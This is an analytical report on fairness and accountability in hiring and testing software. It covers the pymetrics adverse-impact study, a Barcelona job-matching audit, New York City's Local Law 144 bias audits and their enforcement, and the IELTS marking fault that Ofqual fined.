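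A recruiter who stops reading a ranked list after the first few dozen CVs has reviewed everyone she invites but almost none of the applicants she rejects, so she has little chance to correct a mistaken rejection. Wilson and Caliskan (2025), in *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, argue that regulation has paid too little attention to this kind of loss of human control. But there is even less support for removing the recruiter altogether. Zhao and Wei (2026), in *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, examined 40 representative works on recruitment software, and none established that the software could safely make final employment decisions.

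An employer can test whether its recruiters make the decisions themselves by hiding the software's scores from a random half of them and comparing the two groups' shortlists, much as Aka and colleagues did. If the groups choose very different people, the scores are shaping the decision, even if recruiters formally make it. The employer would still have to follow the people it hired to find out which group had chosen better.

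## Records of hiring software in use

Between December 2018 and December 2022, about 3.4 million people played pymetrics' online games as part of a job application. Bommasani and colleagues obtained the company's records of the results, which cover 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. pymetrics could ask the researchers to remove confidential information but couldn't block or edit the findings. Earlier studies of hiring software in use typically covered a single employer or a few positions, whereas these records link the same person's applications across employers.

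pymetrics used neither CVs nor interviews. Applicants played 12 or 16 short games meant to measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks, and each job's model, trained on current employees, recommended those who scored above 0.5. On average, about 58% of a position's applicants got a recommendation.

Like the games, CV rankers and video interviews produce a score, and a cutoff often decides who goes on. Any vendor with hundreds of customers has to choose how to measure group differences across them, and applicants may meet its software at several employers. The study's findings on those two points are therefore relevant to CV and interview screening too. The gaps may differ in size, because a CV contains quite different information from a game.

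### One ratio per vendor or one per job

With all positions pooled, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants. The impact ratio is 0.90, above the four-fifths threshold, and the ratios for Asian and Hispanic applicants also pass. Researchers at pymetrics had published similar pooled results.

People apply for a job, though, not to a vendor, and the US guidelines assess adverse impact job by job. An invented example shows how much this can matter:

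| Job | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 640 of 800 (80%) | 140 of 200 (70%) | 0.88 for white applicants |
| B | 40 of 200 (20%) | 320 of 800 (40%) | 0.50 for Black applicants |
| Both together | 680 of 1,000 (68%) | 460 of 1,000 (46%) | 0.68 for white applicants |

In job B, Black applicants are half as likely as white applicants to get a recommendation, and with 1,000 applicants the gap is far too large to be chance ($z$ is −5.3). Yet the pooled figures suggest that the vendor disadvantages white applicants. The reason is that a group's pooled rate is a weighted average:

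$$s_g = \sum_j w_{gj}\, s_{gj}$$

Here $s_{gj}$ is the group's selection rate in job $j$, and $w_{gj}$ is the share of the group's applications that go to that job. Most Black applicants in the example applied for job A, where nearly all applicants are recommended, so job B hardly affects their average.

Pooling applicants across jobs can also produce a racial gap that does not exist within any single job. Suppose the model for job A recommends 80% of both Black and white applicants, and the model for job B recommends 40% of both. If 800 of 1,000 Black applicants choose job B, 800 of 1,000 white applicants choose job A, and the rest choose the other job, the pooled recommendation rates are 48% for Black applicants and 72% for white applicants, a ratio of 0.67.

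When Bommasani and colleagues calculated the ratios separately for each position, they found many that failed. They counted a position only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant, and they left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had reported their race:

| Group | Pooled selection rate | Positions with enough data | Positions with adverse impact | Share of the group's applications sent to them |
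|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| White | 58.3% | 877 | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% |

Hundreds of tests will produce some significant gaps by luck. The researchers therefore used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which sorts the $m$ tests from the smallest $p$-value to the largest and accepts all those up to the last one, number $k$, that satisfies

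$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m} \times 0.05$$

The correction aims to keep false alarms to about one in twenty of the accepted results. Without it, 136 positions would have shown adverse impact on Black applicants instead of 82. An agency investigating a single employer might reasonably use uncorrected results, since it would be testing a few jobs rather than hundreds.

The 25.9% is the share of Black applicants' applications that went to the 82 positions, including the many that ended in a recommendation. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), the researchers' plain-language summary, gives it as a share of Black applicants, but the share of Black applicants who applied to at least one of these positions was 30.7%.

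The number of missing recommendations is a better measure of the harm. If the models for those positions had recommended Black applicants at the rate of the most successful group, they would have recommended another 11,513 of the 39,986 applications from Black applicants. The average gap at these positions was therefore about 29 percentage points, compared with 5.8 points in the pooled figures. For Asian applicants, the shortfall was 29,320 applications.

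Adding the 11,513 recommendations would raise the pooled rate for Black applicants to about 60%, slightly above the white rate. This suggests that at the other positions Black applicants did about as well as white applicants, or that they tended to apply where the models recommended more people. Either would make the gaps at the 82 positions harder to see in the pooled rates.

Among positions with enough data, 8 of 48 in computing and mathematics showed adverse impact on Black applicants, compared with 2 of 64 in sales. These comparisons are rough because more than half the positions had no occupation code.

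Differences by sex alone were rare, with adverse impact on women at 17 positions and on men at one. Adverse impact was more common when sex and race were combined. About 44% of Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact on Black women, and 35% of Black men's applications went to positions with adverse impact on Black men. Part of the increase may come from the method, because the highest of eight selection rates tends to exceed the highest of four even when the differences are random.

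An earlier audit, paid for by pymetrics, found that the company's code checked models against the four-fifths rule before release. The two findings are compatible because those checks used data from past players of the company's games, not from the people who later applied for a particular job.

The cause of the gaps is less clear. Smith (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring*, interviewed three of the researchers. Sarah Bana guessed that behaviour in the games acts as a proxy for race. One game measures risk tolerance with balloons that can pop, and she noted that risk looks different to someone at the poverty line than to someone who has never missed a meal. She also suspected that the current employees in the training data weren't very diverse, but the study tested neither explanation.

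### Rejection by every employer

Someone who applies to four companies that use pymetrics might receive the same judgement from all of them. Pymetrics stored each person's game results and reused them for any application in the next 330 days, so one poor performance could count against an applicant for most of a year. In 42 cases, different companies used the same model, which guaranteed the same score.

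Few people in the data applied to two companies with the same model, so Bommasani and colleagues looked at everyone who had applied to several positions. They compared how often the models rejected a person everywhere with how often this would happen if the decisions were independent. If position $j$ recommends a share $s_j$ of its applicants, the chance that $k$ independent decisions all go against someone is

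$$P(\text{rejected everywhere}) = \prod_{j=1}^{k} (1 - s_j)$$

The formula treats a person's applications as independent, as if a different person had submitted each one. If every position rejected the average 41.8% of applicants, about 3% of people with four applications would be rejected from all four. The actual figure was 10%. The researchers' baseline uses each position's real rejection rate, so it won't be exactly 3%. Among the 522 people with ten applications, 4%, or about 21 people, were rejected from all ten, which is also more than independence predicts. That group is small, but the excess appeared at every number of applications the researchers examined.

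Independence is a very demanding standard, however. A selection test is supposed to measure something about the applicant, and an applicant who lacks it should do badly more than once, whoever runs the test. Suppose two employers each reject the lower-scoring half of their applicants, and the two sets of scores follow bell curves with a correlation of $r$. The share of people whom both reject is

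$$\frac{1}{4} + \frac{\arcsin(r)}{2\pi}$$

If the decisions were independent, the share would be 25%. If both employers use the same model and the same stored game results, $r$ is 1 and the share is 50%. If applicants played the games again for each employer and the retest correlation was 0.7, the share would still be 37%. In this example, about half of the excess over independence would remain even if everyone played the games again. The rest would come from reusing the first results, which is the part an applicant could fairly complain about.

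For comparison, the researchers turned to Kline, Rose and Walters' fictitious applications to large US companies, most of them in the Fortune 500. They treated CVs as belonging to one applicant if they had the same name and other key details:

| Number of applications | Rejected everywhere, pymetrics | Rejected everywhere, Fortune 500 study | Expected if Fortune 500 decisions were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
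| 4 | 10% | 28.9% | 33.3% |
| 10 | 4% | 3.2% | 6.4% |

The Fortune 500 results fit the assumption of independence well over the whole range ($p = 0.69$). Bommasani and colleagues think this contrast suggests that the excess may be specific to screening by a single vendor.

That reading is plausible, but the comparison gives it only limited support. Kline, Rose and Walters designed their fictitious CVs to be equally appealing, so their study had no weak applicants for several employers to reject. Real applicants differ, and their outcomes would probably have clustered even if each employer had used its own recruiters. A fairer test would follow real people who applied to some employers with the same vendor and others with different ones. The researchers acknowledge that they couldn't measure applicant quality, and that this affects the finding on repeated rejection but not the one on adverse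 impact.

The researchers tested whether some people would fail wherever they applied. They asked pymetrics to run the stored games of 1,000 random applicants through 495 models and got usable results for 939. Nobody failed every model, and 52 models would have recommended even the least successful applicant. This is evidence against the idea that the software had blacklisted a group of people across the whole market.

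Because nobody applies for 495 jobs, in a more realistic version the simulated applicants chose at random from positions connected to their real ones by shared applicants. They needed 25 applications to bring the chance of failing everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if decisions were independent. A recommendation only puts someone in the pool that a recruiter may look at, so getting an interview would usually take more applications.

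The same pattern could appear in CV screening even without a dominant vendor. Bommasani and colleagues point out that models from different companies can reject the same people, especially when they share training data or an underlying model. For example, two CV rankers built on the same language model might reject the same applicants.

### The limits of the data and the vendor's position

Only 40% of applicants reported their race. Some employers didn't let pymetrics ask, so the applicants who didn't report it may differ from those who did. The researchers expect that they undercounted the number of positions with adverse impact, because they had to leave out positions where too few applicants reported their race. The true percentage could still be higher or lower than 10.6%.

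The data also come from many countries. About 16% of applicants gave the United States as their country, 54% gave none, and the most common city was London. Many of the 82 positions may therefore fall outside US law, so the four-fifths rule serves here as a benchmark.

pymetrics was one vendor with an unusual method, and its newest models in the study date from 2022. The records contain nothing about how well anyone did the job, so they can't show whether the models chose good employees, or whether an employer could defend the gaps as job-related. Bana's advice to employers would fill that hole. She suggests letting a random subset of applicants past the first stage, whatever their scores, and seeing how they fare. This would provide outcomes for people the software would have rejected, which ordinary criterion studies lack.

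The records also don't show what recruiters did with the recommendations. Treating "do not recommend" as a rejection is reasonable when a position attracts 2,400 applications. In smaller searches, 18% to 31% of applicants in the bottom half of a ranking could still reach the shortlist, according to research the paper cites. Studies of single employers have had mixed results on whether recommendations improve human decisions. Bommasani and colleagues cite work by Cowgill and others in which following an algorithm brought in better or less traditional applicants. They also cite a study of a large company by Bursell and Roumbanis, in which recruiters discriminated more with algorithmic recommendations than without them.

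Harver, which now owns pymetrics, did not respond to Fortune's request for comment (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds 'clear racial disparities'*), but its published audits give some idea of its position. For 2022, the last year of the study, BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2023) gives a pooled ratio of 0.915 for Black applicants and a verdict of "PASS". Pymetrics' later summary, *Understanding Your Assessment*, covers 2024 and concludes that the assessments are fair. That year, among the groups large enough to compare, Black applicants had the highest pooled selection rate, at 59.0%, compared with 57.1% for white applicants.

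The models may well have improved since 2022. But the 2024 figures leave out the two-thirds of applicants whose race was unknown, and they pool every position, as New York's audits of vendors commonly do. Black applicants also have the highest pooled rate in the invented example, yet they are recommended for job B half as often as white applicants. Harver has the data to settle the question by publishing the ratios for each position.

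pymetrics does deserve credit for handing over its records when most vendors keep theirs private. The researchers worry that their findings will discourage other companies from doing the same, and they suggest that legislators consider requiring access.

### A public employment service in Barcelona

Governments also use matching and profiling software on jobseekers. Austria's employment service had an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three tiers, based partly on their sex and care obligations. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) examines a service closer to ordinary recruitment. Barcelona Activa, the city council's economic development agency, uses a search platform called TalentClue to find candidates for employers. The audit covers about 497,000 records from September 2017 to September 2022, each pairing one candidate with one vacancy.

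An analyst at the agency reads the employer's requirements, turns them into keywords and filters, and searches the database. TalentClue returns matching profiles, and the analyst picks a shortlist for the employer. The platform's filters include age and sex, but nobody recorded which filters or keywords the analysts used, or which profiles the search left out. TalentClue did not disclose its ranking method, even to the agency.

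Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Those shares imply that women's hiring rate was about 0.93 times men's. The shortlists look less even when Galdón-Clavell breaks them down by type of vacancy:

| Type of vacancy | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary below €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
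| Salary €15,000–24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Salary above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |

The gaps between men and women in shortlisting are in the better-paid and more stable jobs. Among candidates aged 46 to 55, analysts shortlisted 13.3% of men and 10.4% of women. In real estate and architecture, women were 27.0% of the candidates matched to vacancies but only 14.6% of those shortlisted. In 15 of the 20 sectors, women's share didn't change significantly between matching and shortlisting.

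Galdón-Clavell argues that an audit of total hires would have made this system look fair and missed all of these gaps. The broader point is sound and matches the pymetrics result. But the totals are for hiring and the breakdowns are for shortlisting, so part of the contrast may come from comparing different stages. The salary figures also seem to cover only some of the records, because men's overall shortlisting rate of 11.89% is higher than their rate in any of the three salary bands. One person can also appear in many records, so tests that treat the records as independent will exaggerate how certain the gaps are.

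The audit can't show whether TalentClue caused any of the differences. The analysts' choices or the candidates' qualifications could explain them equally well, and the data include nothing about skills or experience. Nearly a quarter of the records also lack the candidate's sex. The most striking result is that the data contain nobody aged 55 or over, although this group makes up 15.6% of the city's workforce. Even that could come from how someone cleaned the data.

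The gap between men and women also narrowed over the five years. In 2017 men's shortlisting rate was about 6.5 percentage points higher than women's, and by 2022 the difference was less than 1.3 points. The overall rate fell from about 18% to 9% over the same period, which would shrink any gap measured in points. But the ratio of women's rate to men's also rose, from roughly 0.7 to almost 0.9 if the two groups were about the same size. Galdón-Clavell found no record of a deliberate change that would explain the improvement. She recommends continuous monitoring alongside independent audits, both of which her own auditing firm, Eticas, would be well placed to provide.

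## Bias audits published under New York City's law

Bommasani and colleagues could study pymetrics only because the company gave them its records. New York City has tried to make some of this information public by law. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) bars employers from screening applicants with certain kinds of software unless an independent auditor has calculated the software's impact ratios within the past year and the employer has posted a summary online. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) calls the law a first in the nation.

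The City Council passed the law in November 2021. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) wrote two drafts of the detailed rules before the final version. It began enforcing them on 5 July 2023, six months after the law had formally taken effect.

### Which tools count

The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI to produce a score, classification or recommendation. CV rankers and automated video interviews can qualify. On a plain reading, a machine-scored English test that a call centre uses as a cutoff can also qualify.

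The employer must also use the output to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. The law itself doesn't define that phrase, and the department's rule gave it a narrow meaning. A tool counts only if the employer does one of these things:

- relies on the tool's output alone
- gives the output more weight than any other criterion
- uses the output to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including a person's decision

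Suppose two companies run the payroll clerk's CV through the same ranker. The first gives the score 40% of the weight, and a recruiter's opinion and a work sample 30% each. The second weights all three equally. Only the first company needs an audit, although the clerk gets the same score from both. Most recruiters don't use explicit weights, so an employer has a lot of discretion in deciding that the law doesn't apply. Industry lobbying helped shape the definition, according to research by Groves and colleagues cited in *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), a study of the published audits.

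Under the rule, a computer must also have helped choose the inputs and their weights, so a keyword filter that a recruiter sets up by hand probably falls outside the law. Software that only transcribes interviews does too. According to *New NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection FAQ*, the law firm Fox Rothschild's summary of the city's guidance, an employer may use software without an audit to search a bank of CVs and invite people to apply, because those people haven't applied yet. The law covers fully remote jobs if they belong to an office in the city.

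### What employers have to do

The auditor can't have helped build, sell or use the tool, and can't work for the employer or vendor or have a financial interest in either. The employer still chooses and hires the auditor, or accepts an audit the vendor arranged.

The summary on the employer's website must include the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, their selection rates and impact ratios, and the date the employer started using the tool. It must stay up for six months after the employer last uses the tool.

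Employers must tell applicants who live in the city at least ten business days before the software assesses them, and must say which qualifications and characteristics it will consider. A general notice on the careers page is enough. The notice has to explain how to request another selection process, but under the rule, employers don't have to provide one.

The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use counts as a new violation. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, put the maximum at $547,500 a year, based on one $1,500 violation a day. Each failure to notify a candidate is also a separate violation, so an employer with thousands of applicants might owe more.

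### What the auditor calculates

For a tool that recommends or rejects people, the auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios three times: for the two sexes, for seven racial or ethnic groups, and for the fourteen combinations of the two. These are some of the combined groups in the city's own example of an audit, for a tool that screens CVs:

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
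|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 412 | 215 | 52.2% | 1.00 |
| Black women | 164 | 75 | 45.7% | 0.88 |
| Black men | 226 | 95 | 42.0% | 0.81 |
| Native American or Alaska Native women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | 0.79 |

The last ratio, 0.79, is the only one in the example below 0.8, but it's weak evidence of a problem. If the tool had selected one more of the 17 women, the ratio would have been 0.90. The ratio for Black men passes the four-fifths rule, but a gap that large would occur by chance only about once in 70 tries ($z$ is −2.5). One such gap is less surprising when thirteen groups are compared against the highest, but it deserves more attention than the 0.79. The rule doesn't require a significance test, so a reader would have to work this out from the published numbers.

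The auditor may leave out the impact ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The 17 women make up well under 1%, so the summary could omit the only ratio below 0.8. The employer would still have to publish the group's size and selection rate, and explain why the ratio is missing.

Many tools give a continuous score instead of a recommendation. For these, the auditor finds the median score of all applicants and calculates a scoring rate:

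$$\text{scoring rate}_g = \frac{\text{applicants in group } g \text{ who score above the median}}{\text{all applicants in group } g}$$

The impact ratio is the group's scoring rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. The median is convenient because the auditor doesn't need to know where each employer sets its cutoff. But an employer with 2,400 applicants won't interview half of them, and the ratio at a higher cutoff can differ a lot from the ratio at the median.

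Suppose two groups of the same size have bell-shaped score distributions with the same average, but the second group's scores vary 20% less. Half of each group scores above the median, so the impact ratio is 1.00. If the employer interviews the top tenth of all applicants, it will select about 12.5% of the first group and 7.5% of the second, a ratio of 0.60.

The data normally come from real applicants, and the auditor can pool them across all the employers that use the tool. Pooling can hide large gaps in particular jobs, as the pymetrics records showed. An employer that already uses the tool can rely on a pooled audit only if it has contributed its own data, but the rule sets no minimum share. Suppose an employer supplies 500 of 50,000 records, half of them from women, and the tool recommends 50% of its male applicants and 20% of its female applicants. If the tool recommends half of the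 men and half of the women at all the other employers, the published ratio for women will be 0.99.

If there isn't enough real data for a "statistically significant bias audit", the auditor may use test data instead. The rule doesn't define what makes an audit statistically significant or specify how realistic the test data must be.

### What the law leaves out

An auditor doesn't have to check whether the scores predict job performance or measure anything relevant to the job. A tool that ranked applicants by whether they were born on an even-numbered day would get excellent ratios. The required categories also leave out age and disability, both of which can affect how someone performs in a recorded interview or a timed game. Other laws prohibit discrimination on those grounds, but the published summary won't help an older applicant show that it happened.

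The law does not require an employer to stop using a tool with a low impact ratio. In the city's second example, software scores 168 applicants for "culture fit", and the impact ratio is 0.58 for white applicants and 0.33 for Asian women. These groups are small, but even with thousands of applicants, the employer could publish the same ratios and keep using the software without breaking this law. It might still face a discrimination claim under another law.

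### Why a missing audit proves little

To find out how many employers were publishing audits, Wright and colleagues recruited 155 Cornell University students to search as if they were looking for a job. In October and November 2023, the students searched for audits and notices from 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers drew the list mainly from companies that had recently hired Cornell graduates or were popular for internships. They then checked the students' findings and emailed employers to ask about anything the students had missed.

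| Employers | Number | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Nobody knows how many of the 267 employers with jobs in the city had to publish an audit, so the 95% for which the students found none did not necessarily break the law. If only 14 employers used a tool covered by the law, all 14 might have complied, but if 160 did, fewer than 9% complied. An employer with no audit on record might use no such software, might have decided that its recruiters don't rely on the score enough for the law to apply, or might have posted the audit where the students couldn't find it. Notices were even harder to count, because employers can email them to applicants and the students didn't submit applications.

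Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can confirm that an employer has complied but can't confirm that it hasn't. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them, and some may well have been right.

Employers with bad results also have a reason not to publish them. The fine for not posting an audit is small compared with the cost of a discrimination lawsuit, and a published ratio of 0.6 could help plaintiffs. Several auditors told Groves and colleagues that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer took down a report with ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search, though it may have done so because it had stopped using the tool.

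The published ratios are consistent with this suspicion but don't prove it. The 18 employers had posted 13 different reports containing 386 ratios, only nine of which were below 0.8. Auditors in the companion study said many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fail the four-fifths rule.

### What the published audits contained

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024. Two of the six researchers worked for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns for stronger rules on hiring software, but the team released its data and code so others could check the work. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, one for each tool and type of job. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had published an audit.

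In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This sounds very different from the nine in 386 that Wright and colleagues had found, but the two figures count different things. A full audit contains 23 ratios. If each had a 9 in 386 chance of being low, independently of the others, the share of audits with at least one low ratio would be

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{9}{386}\right)^{23} \approx 0.42$$

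Low ratios tend to occur together, and audits often leave out small groups, so the real share would probably be lower than 42%. The later audits may therefore have been somewhat worse, but by much less than the headline figures suggest. Gerchick and colleagues looked separately at the results by sex, by race and by both combined, and found that 23% of these sets of results included a ratio below 0.8. None of the low ratios came from comparisons by sex alone. In 41% of the sets with low ratios, the tool had favoured white applicants over another group by enough to fail the four-fifths rule. The rest showed no clear pattern.

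Some of the ratios weren't calculated as the rule describes. A group's rate divided by the highest rate can't be more than 1, but 54% of audits had at least one ratio above 1, often because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. This choice can change the result. If a tool selects 60% of a very small group, 50% of white applicants and 40% of Black applicants, the ratio for Black applicants is 0.67 against the small group and 0.80 against white applicants. Not using a very small group as the comparison may be statistically sensible, but readers need to know that the auditor has done this.

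Missing information was a bigger problem. In 83% of audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown, and in several audits the people with missing data far outnumbered the rest. The rule requires a count of these people but nothing about how they fared. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much difference they could make. If $x$ applicants are missing and any of them might belong to group $g$, the group's true selection rate lies between two limits:

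$$\frac{\text{selected}_g}{\text{applicants}_g + x} \;\le\; s_g \;\le\; \frac{\text{selected}_g + x}{\text{applicants}_g + x}$$

In the city's CV example, the tool selected 170 of 390 Black applicants, for an impact ratio of 0.84, but the calculation left out 250 people. If all 250 were Black, the ratio would be 0.51 if the tool had rejected them all and 1.27 if it had selected them all. Both cases are very unlikely. If the missing people had the same racial mix as everyone else, about 38 would be Black, and the ratio could fall only to 0.77, which would still change a pass into a fail.

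Across the published audits that gave the necessary figures, 70% of impact ratios could have been below 0.8 under the extreme assumption and 28% under the milder one. Both percentages assume that the tool rejected every missing member of the group. They show how little some audits can rule out and are not estimates of how many tools were biased.

About three-quarters of the reports used data from real applicants, and 16% used test data. One auditor created applicants' scores with a random number generator, and another report's test data gave every group exactly the same selection rate, so neither audit shows how its tool treats real people.

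The reports based on real applicants could also be hard to interpret. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington all posted audits of HireVue tools that seemed to share some results. The audits may have pooled data from several employers, which would be legal, but an applicant to JetBlue can't tell how much of the audit concerns JetBlue. Gerchick and colleagues couldn't identify the job in 62% of audits. In 86%, they couldn't identify the date the employer first used the tool, although the law requires employers to publish it.

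They also found 2024 versions of only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. They take this as a sign of mixed compliance with the yearly requirement, though some employers may have stopped using the tools. Other employers had replaced the old report at the same web address, which makes it hard to follow a tool over time. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", but the public version of the audit didn't give the number of applicants in each group.

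### The Comptroller's audit and enforcement since

Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law when they wrote their paper. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of DCWP's enforcement of the law between July 2023 and June 2025. According to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the review called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints and the accuracy of the department's compliance checks.

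*NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a vendor's blog post, reports that the department examined 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17. Hoodline (2026), a local news site, describes the 17 as potential cases of noncompliance. That caution is appropriate because the state's auditors face the same difficulty as the students when a company says its tool isn't covered by the law. But borderline cases alone are unlikely to explain the difference between one and 17.

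The law relies on complaints, as Wright and colleagues point out, but the department received only two about hiring tools in the whole period. Some people may have tried to complain and failed, because only three of the auditors' 12 test calls reached the right place. Better call handling would solve only part of the problem. Most applicants don't know whether software scored them or how much weight the employer gave the score, so they have little basis for a complaint even when an employer has broken the law.

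DCI Consulting's blog post *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* says the city agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It also says the review is leading to more investigations and "real penalties" in 2026. DCI sells bias audits, so it benefits if employers expect stricter enforcement.

The official record for 2026 shows less than that. In late August, DCWP's page on the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, showed no change to the rule and no list of penalties. It still carried a note that enforcement "will begin" in July 2023. DCWP (2026) told the City Council that it had sent notices to various industries early in the year to remind them of their legal duties, but its description of this "compliance blitz" doesn't single out hiring software.

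There are better reasons to expect more enforcement. Samuel Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became the department's commissioner around the start of 2026, and the mayor has since given the department more money and staff. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm briefing from November, lists algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities and advises companies to make an inventory of their hiring tools. But the pending rules it describes concern hidden fees and chatbots. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws, which could include this one.

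*Local Law 25 of 2026* (City of New York, 2026) orders a study of how automated hiring tools and other algorithms affect employees. A separate City Council bill would create an office to take complaints about AI and recommend enforcement, according to Hoodline. Neither changes which employers have to publish an audit.

### The case for a first step

Wright and colleagues are among the law's sharpest critics, but they also make a good case for it. Employers have had to ask what their software does, record the results and decide whether they need it. The law has also created work for auditors, who are learning what data they need and how hard it is to get. One employer told the researchers that it had stopped using these tools for jobs in New York City to comply with the law.

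Whether that helped applicants depends on what replaced the software. The employer's recruiters may be more biased than the tool was, and the law doesn't require anyone to audit them. Wright and colleagues suggest that employers publish the same figures for their human alternative. The clerk could then compare the two, if she could find the figures and the employer offered her a choice.

The law has also given the public more information. When Raghavan and colleagues searched vendors' websites in 2019, most didn't discuss adverse impact. Five years later, outsiders could read 116 audits, more than half of which contained a result the employer would probably have preferred not to publish. Gerchick and colleagues could find most of the weaknesses they reported because the law had forced employers to put the documents online.

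The critics mostly want to repair the law. Gerchick and colleagues would make employers register each audit with the city before using a tool, keep old audits online, and show results at the cutoffs they actually use. Wright and colleagues would apply the law to any tool that scores or ranks applicants, however much weight an employer says it gives the result. That change seems the most important, because if employers could still decide for themselves whether the law covered them, nobody could tell what an employer's absence from a public register meant.

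Removing the incentive to hide bad results would be harder. Wright and colleagues note that employers who publish an audit have no legal protection, known as a safe harbour. Such protection would probably lead employers to publish more low ratios, but if it stopped applicants from using those ratios in court, they would lose some of the best evidence the law has given them.

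## Errors and wrongful accusations in language testing

The Office of Qualifications and Examinations Regulation (Ofqual), which regulates exam boards in England, requires the companies behind IELTS and PTE Academic to issue results that reflect how well each candidate did. It can fine a company whose results don't. This standard is stricter than New York City's law, which doesn't require anyone to check that a hiring tool's scores are correct.

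### The IELTS marking fault

In June 2026 Ofqual fined Cambridge English, the University of Cambridge's exam board, £875,000 for sending wrong IELTS results to 62,794 people between August 2023 and September 2025.

Ofqual's *Notice of a Monetary Penalty in respect of Cambridge English* (2026) describes two faults in on-screen IELTS tests, neither of which involved machine learning. Both affected questions in which candidates fill gaps in sentences. Examiners mark IELTS writing and speaking, while a program marks the listening and reading tests by comparing each answer with a key written by human experts.

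The first fault put answer keys in the wrong order as they passed from the system that held the test to the one that marked it. If the right words for two gaps were "river" and "bridge" and the key swapped them, a candidate who answered correctly would get no marks, and one who mixed the words up would get two. The second fault involved accents and other symbols on letters, which IELTS policy is to ignore. In some circumstances, a candidate who typed "hôtel" for "hotel" would have scored 0 instead of 1.

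Both faults mostly hurt people who knew the answer, which fits the pattern of corrections:

| | Number | Share of all tests |
|---|---|---|
| Tests taken | 7,786,614 | 100% |
| Tests with at least one wrong mark | 93,865 | 1.2% |
| People with a wrong listening or reading score | 62,794 | 0.8% |
| Overall scores changed | 21,717 | 0.28% |
| Overall scores lowered | 1,115 | 0.01% |

An error rate near 1% sounds small, but 1% of 7.8 million tests is about 78,000.

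The low rate also helps explain why nobody noticed for two years. The corrections raised the average overall score by only about 0.001 of a band, so the averages would have looked normal. Checking individual questions should have worked better, because strong candidates do worse than weak ones on a question whose answer key is in the wrong order. Ofqual doesn't say whether Cambridge English made this check, but it calls the monitoring and error detection inadequate. Cambridge English found the fault only when it fixed a problem with its error monitoring.

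An independent audit traced the causes to a modernisation programme that began in 2019, in which Cambridge English changed its systems without enough design work, documentation or testing. In 2020, after earlier breaches involving answer keys, Cambridge English had assured Ofqual that its marking systems were robust.

IELTS reports scores from 0 to 9 in half bands, and all but two of the corrections to overall scores were half a band. That can be enough to lose a university place. For example, if a university requires 6.5 overall and at least 6 in each skill, an applicant with 7, 7, 6.5 and 6 qualifies. If the fault lowers her reading score from 6 to 5.5, she no longer qualifies, even though her overall score is still 6.5. About two-thirds of the people with a wrong listening or reading score had a correct overall score, so counting only wrong overall scores would miss cases like hers.

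Immigration rules often depend on a CEFR level, and the fault put 2,740 results at the wrong one. The level needed is also rising, to B2, for people who want to settle in the UK. The government won't provide extra funding for English lessons to help them reach it, according to a ministerial answer from November (UK Parliament, *Immigration*, 2026).

Among the people with wrong results, 1,108 had taken the secure version of IELTS that the UK accepts for visas. Of these, 279 (25%) had received the wrong CEFR level, compared with about 4% of the others. The notice doesn't explain the difference.

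Cambridge English found four cases in which a wrong result had affected someone's eligibility for a visa, and all four people later met the requirement on a retake. It also received 19 complaints about missed opportunities, upheld two and paid compensation. These figures probably understate the harm, because someone who lost a university place in 2023 didn't hear about the fault until late 2025 and may have been unable to prove what a correct score would have changed. Ofqual saw no evidence of serious harm from other organisations' use of the results, but warned that nobody can fully verify how they used them.

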